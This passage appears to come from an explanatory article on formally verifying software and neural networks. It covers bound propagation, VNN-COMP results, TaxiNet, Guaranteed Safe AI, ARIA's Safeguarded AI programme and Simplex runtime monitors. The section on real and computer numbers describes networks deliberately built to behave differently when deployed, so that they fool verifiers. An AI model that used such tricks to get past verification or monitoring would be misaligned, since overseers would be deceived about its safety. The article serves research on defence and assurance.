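The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. It used the size stated in the file without checking it and tried to reserve more memory than the computer had.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results, but none were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were where proved code met unproved code and relied on assumptions about it, so tests are most valuable at those boundaries.

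Finally, a proof's assumptions about the processor and its surroundings can be wrong. The xv6 proof exposed an error in the official RISC-V model, which describes the hardware. Most models also leave out running time. An encryption routine can compute the right answer and still reveal its key, because some keys take longer to process than others. Philipp's SPARK project looks for such leaks with measuring tools, which can find a leak but can't prove that there are none. A proof about the drone's stopping distance may no longer apply once the brakes wear.

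### Is a specification easier to review than code?

If models write the code and the proof, most of the remaining human work is in the specification. For FrodoKEM, Philipp supervised the agent for about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. He calls this single comparison illustrative. He sees checking the specification against the published standard as his main remaining duty, and the FrodoKEM fault shows that this check is necessary. The runtime and kernel bugs show that faults can also lie outside the specification.

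The usual reply is that specifications are much shorter than the work they save people from reading. Mathematics has extreme examples. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es…*, the definition of what it proves fits on one line and was already in Lean's mathematical library, so Alpöge didn't write it.

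For software, though, reading the theorem's definitions should be compared with reading the code, since hardly anyone reviews a program by reading its proof. For xv6, reading the definitions instead of the kernel saves a reviewer less than a third of the lines, and far fewer programmers can read Rocq than C. A mathematical statement can also be disputed after its proof has been checked. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians are debating whether the statement in OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, answers the original question.

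Specifications are easiest to review when people already agree on what the words mean, as they do for sorting or a published encryption standard. Specifications also change less often than code, which may matter more than being easy to review. If agents rewrite the drone's limiter every week, someone who relies on reading the code has to read it every week, while the specification needs another review only when the drone's requirements change.

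## How is a neural network verified, and how far does the method scale?

None of the proofs described so far covers the drone's planner. Its behaviour comes from trained numbers, and there is usually no short explanation of why they work that a person or a language model could write down as an invariant. Researchers have therefore built a separate kind of tool, the neural-network verifier. It takes a network N, a set X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs, and tries to settle whether

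N(x) is in S for every x in X.

If the property is false, there is a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside S. A verifier that finds neither a proof nor a counterexample within the time limit does not settle whether the property holds.

The property most often verified is local robustness. An engineer takes one image that the network classifies correctly and lets every pixel value change by at most a small amount ε. The network is robust at that image if it gives the same answer for every image in this set. Testing cannot prove robustness because there are too many images to try. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each is a whole number that can change by at most 1, the set contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶.

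### A network with two units

Many networks are built from ReLU units (short for rectified linear unit). Such a unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This network has two of them:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The network could be a toy planner that turns the distance to the nearest obstacle, x metres, into a speed of y metres per second. Suppose x lies between 0 and 2, and y must never exceed 1.5.

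The property is true. Up to x = 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x. Beyond that, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1. A verifier needs a method that also works for thousands of units, and the simplest is to pass a range of values through each unit in turn:

- x is between 0 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2.
- x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 1.
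- y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5. The upper bound of 2 combines an output of 2 from the first unit with an output of 0 from the second. No single x produces both, because the first unit outputs 2 only at x = 2 and the second outputs 0 only when x is at most 1.

One remedy is to split the problem at x = 1. In the lower half, the second unit outputs 0 and y is at most 1. In the upper half, x is between 1 and 2 and x − 1 is between 0 and 1, so the ranges alone still allow y = 2. If the verifier also keeps the formulas, it gets y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Both halves satisfy the property, so the proof is complete.

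### Bounds first, cases second

The verifier had to split because it could not determine whether the second unit's sum was positive. The first unit's sum is never negative on this range, so that unit is already decided. With k undecided units, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and about 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Verifiers therefore try to get by without splitting. If the sum z of an undecided unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, two straight lines enclose its output:

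αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the toy planner, the lower line for the second unit is α(x − 1), so y is at most x − α(x − 1). With α = 0, the bound is x, which reaches 2 on the range and is no better than before. With α = 1, the bound is x − (x − 1) = 1, and the property follows without a split. Passing such lines from layer to layer is called bound propagation. The best-known verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to get the tightest bounds it can.

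In larger networks, even the best slopes may leave the bounds too loose to prove the property. The verifier then uses branch-and-bound. It picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into the case where the unit's sum is positive and the case where it isn't, and computes new bounds for each. It drops every case whose bounds prove the property and splits the others again. Good bounds can settle most cases early, but at worst the number of cases still doubles with every undecided unit.

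### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) how to build ReLU units into an SMT solver, the kind of tool behind Dafny and Verus. The rest of a ReLU network consists of linear equations, which solvers handle well. But writing each unit as "either positive or zero" makes the search grow exponentially, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. Reluplex first solves the linear equations as if each unit's input and output were unrelated, then corrects the units whose values don't match. It splits a unit into its two cases only if corrections keep failing.

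The team also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the statement "x or y" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A network can add up the values of four such statements, with a few more units to rule out fractions. A proof that the total stays below 4 then shows that the four statements can't all be true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

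The main test for Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Every network takes five numbers about the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A property might be that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, but some of the original checks took days and others never finished.

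### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The same ACAS Xu problems are now a routine part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. The set has 186 problems because four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and that α,β-CROWN often needed less than 3 seconds. Solving a problem means either proving that the network satisfies the property or finding a counterexample that shows it doesn't, as happened in 47 cases.

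The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had counted eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, and a year later there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal cost, most of them with a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN won. Of 3,373 problems in the regular track, it proved 1,982 and found counterexamples for 1,182. That leaves 209, including one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

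| Task of the networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | about 6 min on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classify small images, with transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs, with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
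| Classify small images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tools had no trouble with the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are far smaller, but their attention mechanism uses functions that are harder than ReLU to enclose between straight lines. That benchmark also excludes every image that a simple method could verify, so 123 out of 200 isn't a typical success rate for small transformers. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

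Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Nobody has refuted any of them, but the benchmark is badly suited to exposing a false proof because its designers removed images with known counterexamples. ACT also got ten results wrong on other benchmarks, so it is too early to count the 200 problems as solved.

An engineer may care more about the share of ordinary images for which a proof succeeds. One of the competition's benchmarks uses networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be robust and provable. The best case was a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly, and for 66.0% α,β-CROWN could also prove that its answer stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proved share fell to 60.3%, and 14.3% of the checks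 were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. When the allowed change was 8 steps, a network of the first kind classified 57.2% of the images correctly and had proofs for 35.5%.

These images are thumbnails, and the guarantee covers only tiny changes to brightness and colour. A drone's planner has to deal with rain, glare and unfamiliar buildings in much larger images. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes training a network towards a property and verifying that property as two parallel pipelines. Kaulen's networks combine the two, but the proofs still take a lot of computation.

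### A network in control of a machine

The checks described so far treat each of the network's outputs separately. But a controller's output changes the physical world, which changes its next input. Verifiers for this closed loop start with a set of possible states, such as positions and speeds, and bound the network's commands for all of them. They use these bounds and the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach by the next control step, then repeat the procedure from that set.

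Each set has to be a little too large, because exact sets quickly become too complicated, and the excess carries over into the next step. Suppose a drone is x metres from the point where it should hover, and every second its controller orders a move of −x/2. The distance halves each second, so if x starts between −1 and 1, the drone is within a millimetre of its target after ten seconds. But a verifier that used only intervals would combine a position between −1 and 1 with a move between −0.5 and 0.5, and conclude that the drone could be 1.5 metres away after one second. This bound grows by half every second and reaches almost 58 metres after ten.

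The solution is again to keep the formula x − x/2, which preserves the move's dependence on the position. Real controllers and physics aren't this simple, so the tools use polynomials with an added error term, which can still grow. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools worked on 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration while the car in front brakes. The state has six dimensions (the position, speed and acceleration of each car). The cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart, and the verifier has to show that the gap stays large enough for the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps.

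The model of the control loop must also match the machine. The controllers in these problems read the state at fixed intervals and hold their command constant in between. One tool, immrax, can only model the controller as reacting continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different machine.

Five seconds is a short time for a car, so to cover a journey of any length, engineers can use the idea behind loop invariants. They look for a set of states that includes the starting state, excludes all unsafe states, and that the machine cannot leave in a single step. To prove stability, they also need a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that decreases at every step until the machine is at or close to its target. In both cases the verifier needs to analyse only one step, and the result holds for any number of steps.

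The 2026 VNN-COMP results include an example with six state dimensions and no time limit, a controller for a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. Verifiers had to check stability in 80 randomly sampled regions, each containing the states with V between two given values. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, each proved stability in 68 regions and found counterexamples in the other 12, so the condition doesn't hold everywhere in the sampled regions. No other tool proved stability in any of them. The benchmark also replaces the usual equations for the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, and has 275 parameters in total.

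### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most of these proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations. In the toy planner, y is exactly 1 for every real x of at least 1. But ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent only every eighth whole number near 100 million, so at x = 100,000,000 a computer rounds x − 1 back up to 100,000,000, and y becomes 0. For x between 0 and 2, rounding errors are far too small to push y from 1 to above 1.5. A large network, however, adds up millions of rounded numbers, and if a verifier proved its property with almost no margin, rounding errors could break it.

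Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such errors into an attack. They took a trained network and a complete verifier, which should always reach the right answer given enough time. They found inputs that the verifier certified as robust even though a tiny permitted change altered the network's answer. Their starting images were synthetic, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images.

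A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors and still be wrong about the deployed network. One reason is that the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, and 1 when the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors order additions for speed, and the order can vary between machines. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and behave differently when deployed. These networks fooled every verifier tested. Someone has to design such a network deliberately, so these attacks matter most when a network comes from an untrusted supplier. The result doesn't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with.

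One response is to verify the code that runs the network, in the number format it actually uses. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of network code, from single functions to complete networks. One of its examples is SoftSign, a function that never decreases over the real numbers but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. PyRAT, one of the competition's tools, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

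Rounding also makes it hard to judge a counterexample. In earlier years, VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample even if it only came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The organisers now run each proposed counterexample through one fixed program and require an exact violation before they penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this program also rounds, so borderline cases have no answer that is valid on every computer.

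### Certificates for a verifier's answer

When a neural-network verifier reports a proof, it usually outputs only the word "unsat" (unsatisfiable), as Z3 does for Verus. Verifiers have bugs, so that answer can be wrong. The competition organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from nnenum. One benchmark of 60 problems contains hidden counterexamples that the usual searches tend to miss, and NeuralSAT got 8 of those problems wrong.

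Verifiers could supply certificates, as some SMT solvers do. For the toy planner, a certificate would list the two cases and, for each, the facts that contradict a speed above 1.5:

- If x ≤ 1, then y = x. Together with y > 1.5, this gives 1.5 < y = x ≤ 1, which is impossible.
- If x ≥ 1, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together with y > 1.5, this gives 1.5 < 1, which is impossible.

A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every x and that the listed facts lead to the contradictions. For a larger network, the certificate also gives a multiplier for each inequality. The checker multiplies each inequality by its number, adds the results, and looks for a contradiction such as 0 > 0.5.

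The difficulty with certificates is their size. A proof with a million cases needs a certificate that covers all of them, and the checker has to calculate exactly or account for every rounding error, while the fastest verifiers get their speed from approximate arithmetic. Research groups, including the team behind NeuralSAT, have published methods for producing certificates since at least 2022. Ladner and colleagues describe making certificates compulsory in VNN-COMP as a longer-term goal. For now, accepting α,β-CROWN's proofs of 1,982 properties requires trusting α,β-CROWN itself. A certificate also establishes only what the theorem states. If the theorem is about real numbers, a perfect checker will confirm it even if rounding makes the deployed network violate the property.

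Another approach is to prove the verifier itself correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a formally verified robustness certifier.

### Language models and retraining

Language models have made proofs about code much easier to write, but they do little to help with the search involved in verifying a neural network. The hard part is computing bounds for a huge number of cases, which specialised software on a graphics processor does far better than a model that writes proof steps. Proof assistants aren't built for the job either. The obvious method of defining the network inside Rocq, Lean or Isabelle and calling an outside verifier from there doesn't work in practice (Daggitt, 2026). Even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters, and just writing one down may crash the proof assistant.

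Models can help to write the verifiers, though. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems in the regular track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, solved 1,378, but it ran without a graphics processor. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques. Bak helped to create nnenum and co-organises the competition, so a team without his expertise might not do as well. AI agents have also written proved checkers for the certificates of SMT solvers, and writing checkers for network certificates would be a similar task.

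Retraining is a harder problem than editing code. When a programmer rewrites the drone's limiter, the contract stays the same and much of the old argument may survive. Retraining usually changes nearly all of a network's parameters at once, and every bound in the old proof was calculated from the old values. Even one parameter can matter. If retraining turned the toy planner into

y = ReLU(x) − 0.4 × ReLU(x − 1),

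the speed at x = 2 would be 1.6, and the property would be false.

The engineer therefore has to run the verifier again on every property. That takes little human work, and the competition's time limits for all 186 ACAS Xu problems total at most six hours. But the verifier may find a counterexample to a property that the old network satisfied, or run out of time, and then someone has to change the training and try again. Researchers have worked on transferring proofs between a network and approximate copies of it, such as versions with rounded parameters. The competition's new specification language can also express properties of two networks together, so an engineer could ask whether the new planner's speeds always stay within 0.1 metres per second of the old one's. If a verifier proved that, the old bound of 1 would give a bound of 1.1 for the new planner, which is still below 1.5.

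## Which requirements on a learned component can be stated formally?

A neural-network verifier needs a set of inputs and a set of safe outputs. "The commanded speed never exceeds 20 metres per second" fits this form easily. If N(x) is the speed that the drone's planner commands for the camera image x, the requirement is

N(x) ≤ 20 for every array x of pixel values.

A verifier may fail to prove this for a large network, but nobody has to argue about what it means. "Every pedestrian is detected" looks similar. If D is a network that looks for people, the requirement is

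D(x) = "pedestrian" for every x in P,

where P is the set of images that show a pedestrian. The trouble is that nobody can write down P.

### Pixels and pedestrians

A small colour image of 360 by 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers. Someone would have to define which arrays of 216,000 numbers belong to P, and the obvious definitions all fail:

- P could be a list of images that people have labelled. The requirement then covers only those images, and the drone will probably never see any of them again.
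- P could contain every image in which a second network finds a pedestrian. A proof would then show that the two networks agree, but both might miss a person in a wheelchair.
- P could contain every image that a camera would take with a person less than 30 metres in front of it. This is closer to what people mean, but it describes the world and not the pixels. To use it in a proof, someone would need a model of bodies, clothes, light and cameras.

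No definition over pixels alone could be right in every case. A life-size photograph on the side of a bus can produce the same array as a real person, so the same x would have to be in P in one case and outside it in the other. A child hidden behind a parked van doesn't appear in the image at all.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled, but it covers only tiny changes to the pixel values, such as 2 steps out of 255. If a pedestrian in black trousers moves sideways by one pixel in front of a white wall, some values change by more than 200 steps. The proof doesn't cover the new image, so a network can be robust at every test image and still miss the same person a moment later. Robustness can even be the wrong requirement. In thick fog, a distant pedestrian may differ from the background by only 2 steps, so the permitted changes include removing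 the pedestrian from the scene.

### Requirements on the whole machine

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, positions and changes over time, not pixels. "The drone never comes within 2 metres of a person" is much easier to state than a requirement on the network, because it involves only distances. Under this requirement, the network can make mistakes as long as they don't bring the drone within 2 metres of anyone.

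The proof still has to connect the positions of things to the images the network receives. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) call the lack of a mathematical model for this connection a central challenge. They study a network that lands an aircraft by camera. A runway has a known shape, so the geometry of the camera determines where its edges appear in the image. They write this geometry as extra network layers in front of the controller, so an ordinary verifier can analyse both together. Pedestrians don't have a standard shape, so this method doesn't carry over to them.

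Another way is to learn the scene model. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains a second network to produce runway images from an aircraft's position and heading, and verifies the two networks as a single network. The result covers the images the generator can produce, but there is no proof that these include everything a real camera would record.

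### TaxiNet

The most thoroughly studied example is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to the centreline in degrees. A controller uses these two estimates to steer.

Even here, the requirements differ. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) used two looser limits from an industrial partner: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, to keep it on the taxiway, and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from the centreline.

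Păsăreanu and colleagues didn't try to verify the network, which has 24 layers. They replaced the camera and the network with tables of error rates, measured on 11,108 images for which the true position was known. They divided the taxiway into five strips and the headings into three classes. This is the table for headings:

| True heading | Network reports straight | Reports left | Reports right |
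|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The team combined these tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. They then used a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the chance of reaching a given state, to find how likely the aircraft is to break either limit within a certain number of steps.

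The published figures illustrate this. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight. The controller turns right with a probability of 26.6%, mostly because the network mistakes a straight heading for a left one. The aircraft is now to the right of the centreline and heading right. From there, the network's errors make the controller turn right again with a probability of 3.7%, which in this coarse model takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. The chance of this sequence is 26.6% × 3.7%, or about 1%.

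The team also added a check that uses rules about values inside the network to flag images the network is likely to get wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and the network was more accurate on these. With the check, the chance of the two wrong turns falls to about 0.4%.

The model treats each image as an independent random draw, so the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, glare that spoils one image would probably spoil the next nine as well. Wrong headings would also tend to repeat, making two wrong turns in a row more likely than in the model.

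The error rates are estimates. The network never reported "right" for any of the 2,101 images with a left heading, but at 95% confidence the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system to account for this uncertainty. However, they left out errors that never occurred in the data, and the calculation became too slow for all but very short runs.

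### Working backwards from the safety goal

Error tables show how often a network is wrong, but not which errors matter. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) let TaxiNet's answers be arbitrarily wrong and calculated which wrong answers the aircraft could tolerate.

1. They modelled the controller and the aircraft, with any estimate possible at every step.
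2. They marked the states in which the aircraft breaks a limit.
3. A program worked backwards from these states to find the estimates that lead to them.
4. The sequences of estimates that remain form the weakest assumption, the least that the network has to satisfy to keep the aircraft safe.

In the simplest version there are three positions and three headings, so the network can give nine answers. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre and heading right. Three of the nine answers are safe:

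- right of the centre and heading right, which is correct;
- right of the centre and heading straight;
- in the centre and heading right.

The last two answers are wrong but harmless, because the controller turns left in all three cases. The other six would make it go straight or turn right, and the aircraft would break a limit.

This gives engineers a requirement on the network that follows from the safety of the aircraft. But the requirement covers every image taken when the aircraft is in a given position, so proving it would again need a model of the scene. Engineers can still test the network against it, since each test image comes with the aircraft's true position. Boeing used requirements like this one to work out what the network should do.

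A second version of the assumption uses only the network's estimates, so a monitor can check it while the aircraft is moving. With 101 positions and three headings, the monitor needs only 301 states. The model checker confirmed that the aircraft never breaks a limit while the monitor enforces the assumption.

A monitor can do this without knowing where the aircraft is because the model has a fixed starting point and no wind or skidding, so the commands alone determine the position. On a real taxiway, this guarantee would depend on how accurately the model predicts the aircraft's movement. The network will also almost certainly violate the assumption in a long enough run, and the system then needs a fallback.

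### When the world stops matching the model

Each of these results is conditional. If W describes the world and S is the safety requirement, the proof establishes

W implies S.

If W is false, the proof is still correct but gives no information about S. For TaxiNet, W includes the claims that the test images are representative and that the mix of images won't change. Snow on the centreline would make W false. Researchers call such a change distribution shift, which means that the inputs in use no longer follow the pattern of the training or test data.

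Even a moderate shift can raise the risk of error while the network, controller and proof stay the same. Suppose evening light made TaxiNet mistake a right heading for a left one twice as often, in 21.4% of cases instead of 10.7%. The chance of the two wrong turns would nearly double, from 1% to 1.9%.

Engineers can make W more detailed. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and measures an error rate for each group. This helps with the change from day to night, but not with snow if none of the images show any.

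Researchers can also assume a kind of disturbance instead of measuring it. *SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to every pixel of the images that reach a version of TaxiNet. The simulated aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline and has 100 metres to correct this. With the noise, its probability of getting within 1 metre is below 90%. This result needed only 381 samples, but fog and glare don't change each pixel independently, so it may be a poor guide to performance in bad weather.

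Proofs about ordinary software depend on assumptions too, for example about the processor. But a processor doesn't usually behave differently when it snows.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Some researchers want to use conditional proofs of this kind for far more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

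Most of the dispute is about the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he doubts that anyone could obtain accurate enough models and data on starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection to proposals that need a formal model of human biology, and compares requiring such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

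Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions, because he expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics and adversaries to become much more powerful. For self-driving vehicles, he wants formal models at several levels, from the chips to the effects on society, and certificates that a machine can check.

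Better mathematics would help to find proofs, as AI systems have already done for software. It would help much less with finding out how people behave at a crossing, which takes observation. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them, but someone still has to choose axioms that describe the world.

A better reply is that a world model can be incomplete and still useful. Engineers can limit the drone's speed without any model of the world, and they need only a few facts about its brakes, sensors and surroundings to show that it can stop in time. To be cautious, they can assume the worst braking and the strongest wind they expect. This works for machines with a narrow task and a few well-understood ways to cause harm. It doesn't answer the critics when the harm depends on human biology or on what people do with a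 system's advice.

The sides also disagree about whether the network could be replaced. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a tool that analyzes a trained network, writes Python code for the algorithm it has learned, and then proves that code correct in Dafny. The example network adds numbers, and addition has an exact definition that the code can be checked against. If the same tool extracted a pedestrian detector as readable code, engineers could inspect it, but they still couldn't write its postcondition.

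Finally, developers would have to accept the restrictions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that building only verified systems instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. *Provably Safe AI* proposes solving this with a law that bans artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as countries ban the sale of drugs without them.

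### What happened to ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees in real applications. These demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

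The programme had three strands: tools for writing world models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams joined the applications strand in April 2025. The programme has since changed a great deal.

- In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.
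- It moved the £18 million for that strand to the tools. As Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.
- It cancelled the second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity its main area of application. The teams from the first round could finish their projects.
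- Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser.

By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight new cybersecurity projects with total funding of £22 million. The toolkit was still being built and tested. One of the original application teams had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and modelled its processes mathematically. The page doesn't report a finished safety guarantee for any physical machine with a learned component. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

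ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it doesn't show that such guarantees are impossible. But the programme has moved towards problems whose specifications are easier to write. For a secure network connection, the inputs and outputs are data with exact definitions, and the specification doesn't require a model of pedestrians. Ammann still names cyber-physical systems as a later goal. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and Dickson's objection is about those assumptions.

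### Planners that use language

Suppose the drone's planner is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. A customer tells it, "Leave the parcel behind the red house and don't disturb anyone."

The methods used on TaxiNet do not suit a component that writes plans from instructions and scenes. Păsăreanu and colleagues could measure error rates because the aircraft had five positions and three headings, but there is no table of error rates for every possible instruction, scene and plan. A verifier also could not compare "approach quietly from the garden" with a safe set, as it could a speed, because the sentence has no exact meaning. "Don't disturb anyone" is vague even to someone who can see the whole garden. Zheng and colleagues give "select a safe landing site" as a similar example, because its meaning depends on the context, the uncertainty and the state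 of the aircraft.

They recommend making the model write its results in a restricted form with a defined meaning. The drone's planner might be allowed only four commands: fly to a point, hover, lower the parcel and return. An ordinary program could then check that every plan stays inside the permitted airspace and leaves enough battery charge. Engineers could prove that program correct, because its input is a list of commands and coordinates.

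The same approach can describe the scene as a list of objects with positions, which one component produces from camera images and later components reason about. Each entry should include its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and the component should be able to report "unknown". A planner can then provably keep at least 2 metres away from every person on the list. But Zheng and colleagues warn that correct reasoning about the list can still lead to wrong conclusions about the street if the list leaves out a pedestrian.

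Language models can also help write the requirements. Zheng and colleagues describe TARGET, a system in which a model translates traffic rules into a small formal language. Other software checks the translation and turns it into test scenarios for self-driving cars. A translation can pass these checks and still omit an exception in the original rule, so a person has to compare it with the rule.

None of this makes the original instruction precise. If the model picks the wrong red house, its plan can stay within the permitted airspace and avoid everyone on the list but still deliver the parcel to the wrong address.

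## Can proved software keep an unproved learned component safe?

The drone's limiter keeps every speed command in range, but a speed within that range can still take the drone into a wall. To prevent this, the proved software has to track where the drone is heading and take over from the planner in time. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides a complex controller when the system is about to become unsafe.

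The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while a machine was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has four parts:

- The complex controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It can be a neural network or a human pilot.
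- The backup controller does something simple, such as braking.
- The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if the complex controller had its way a little longer.
- The switch passes on the complex controller's command or the backup's.

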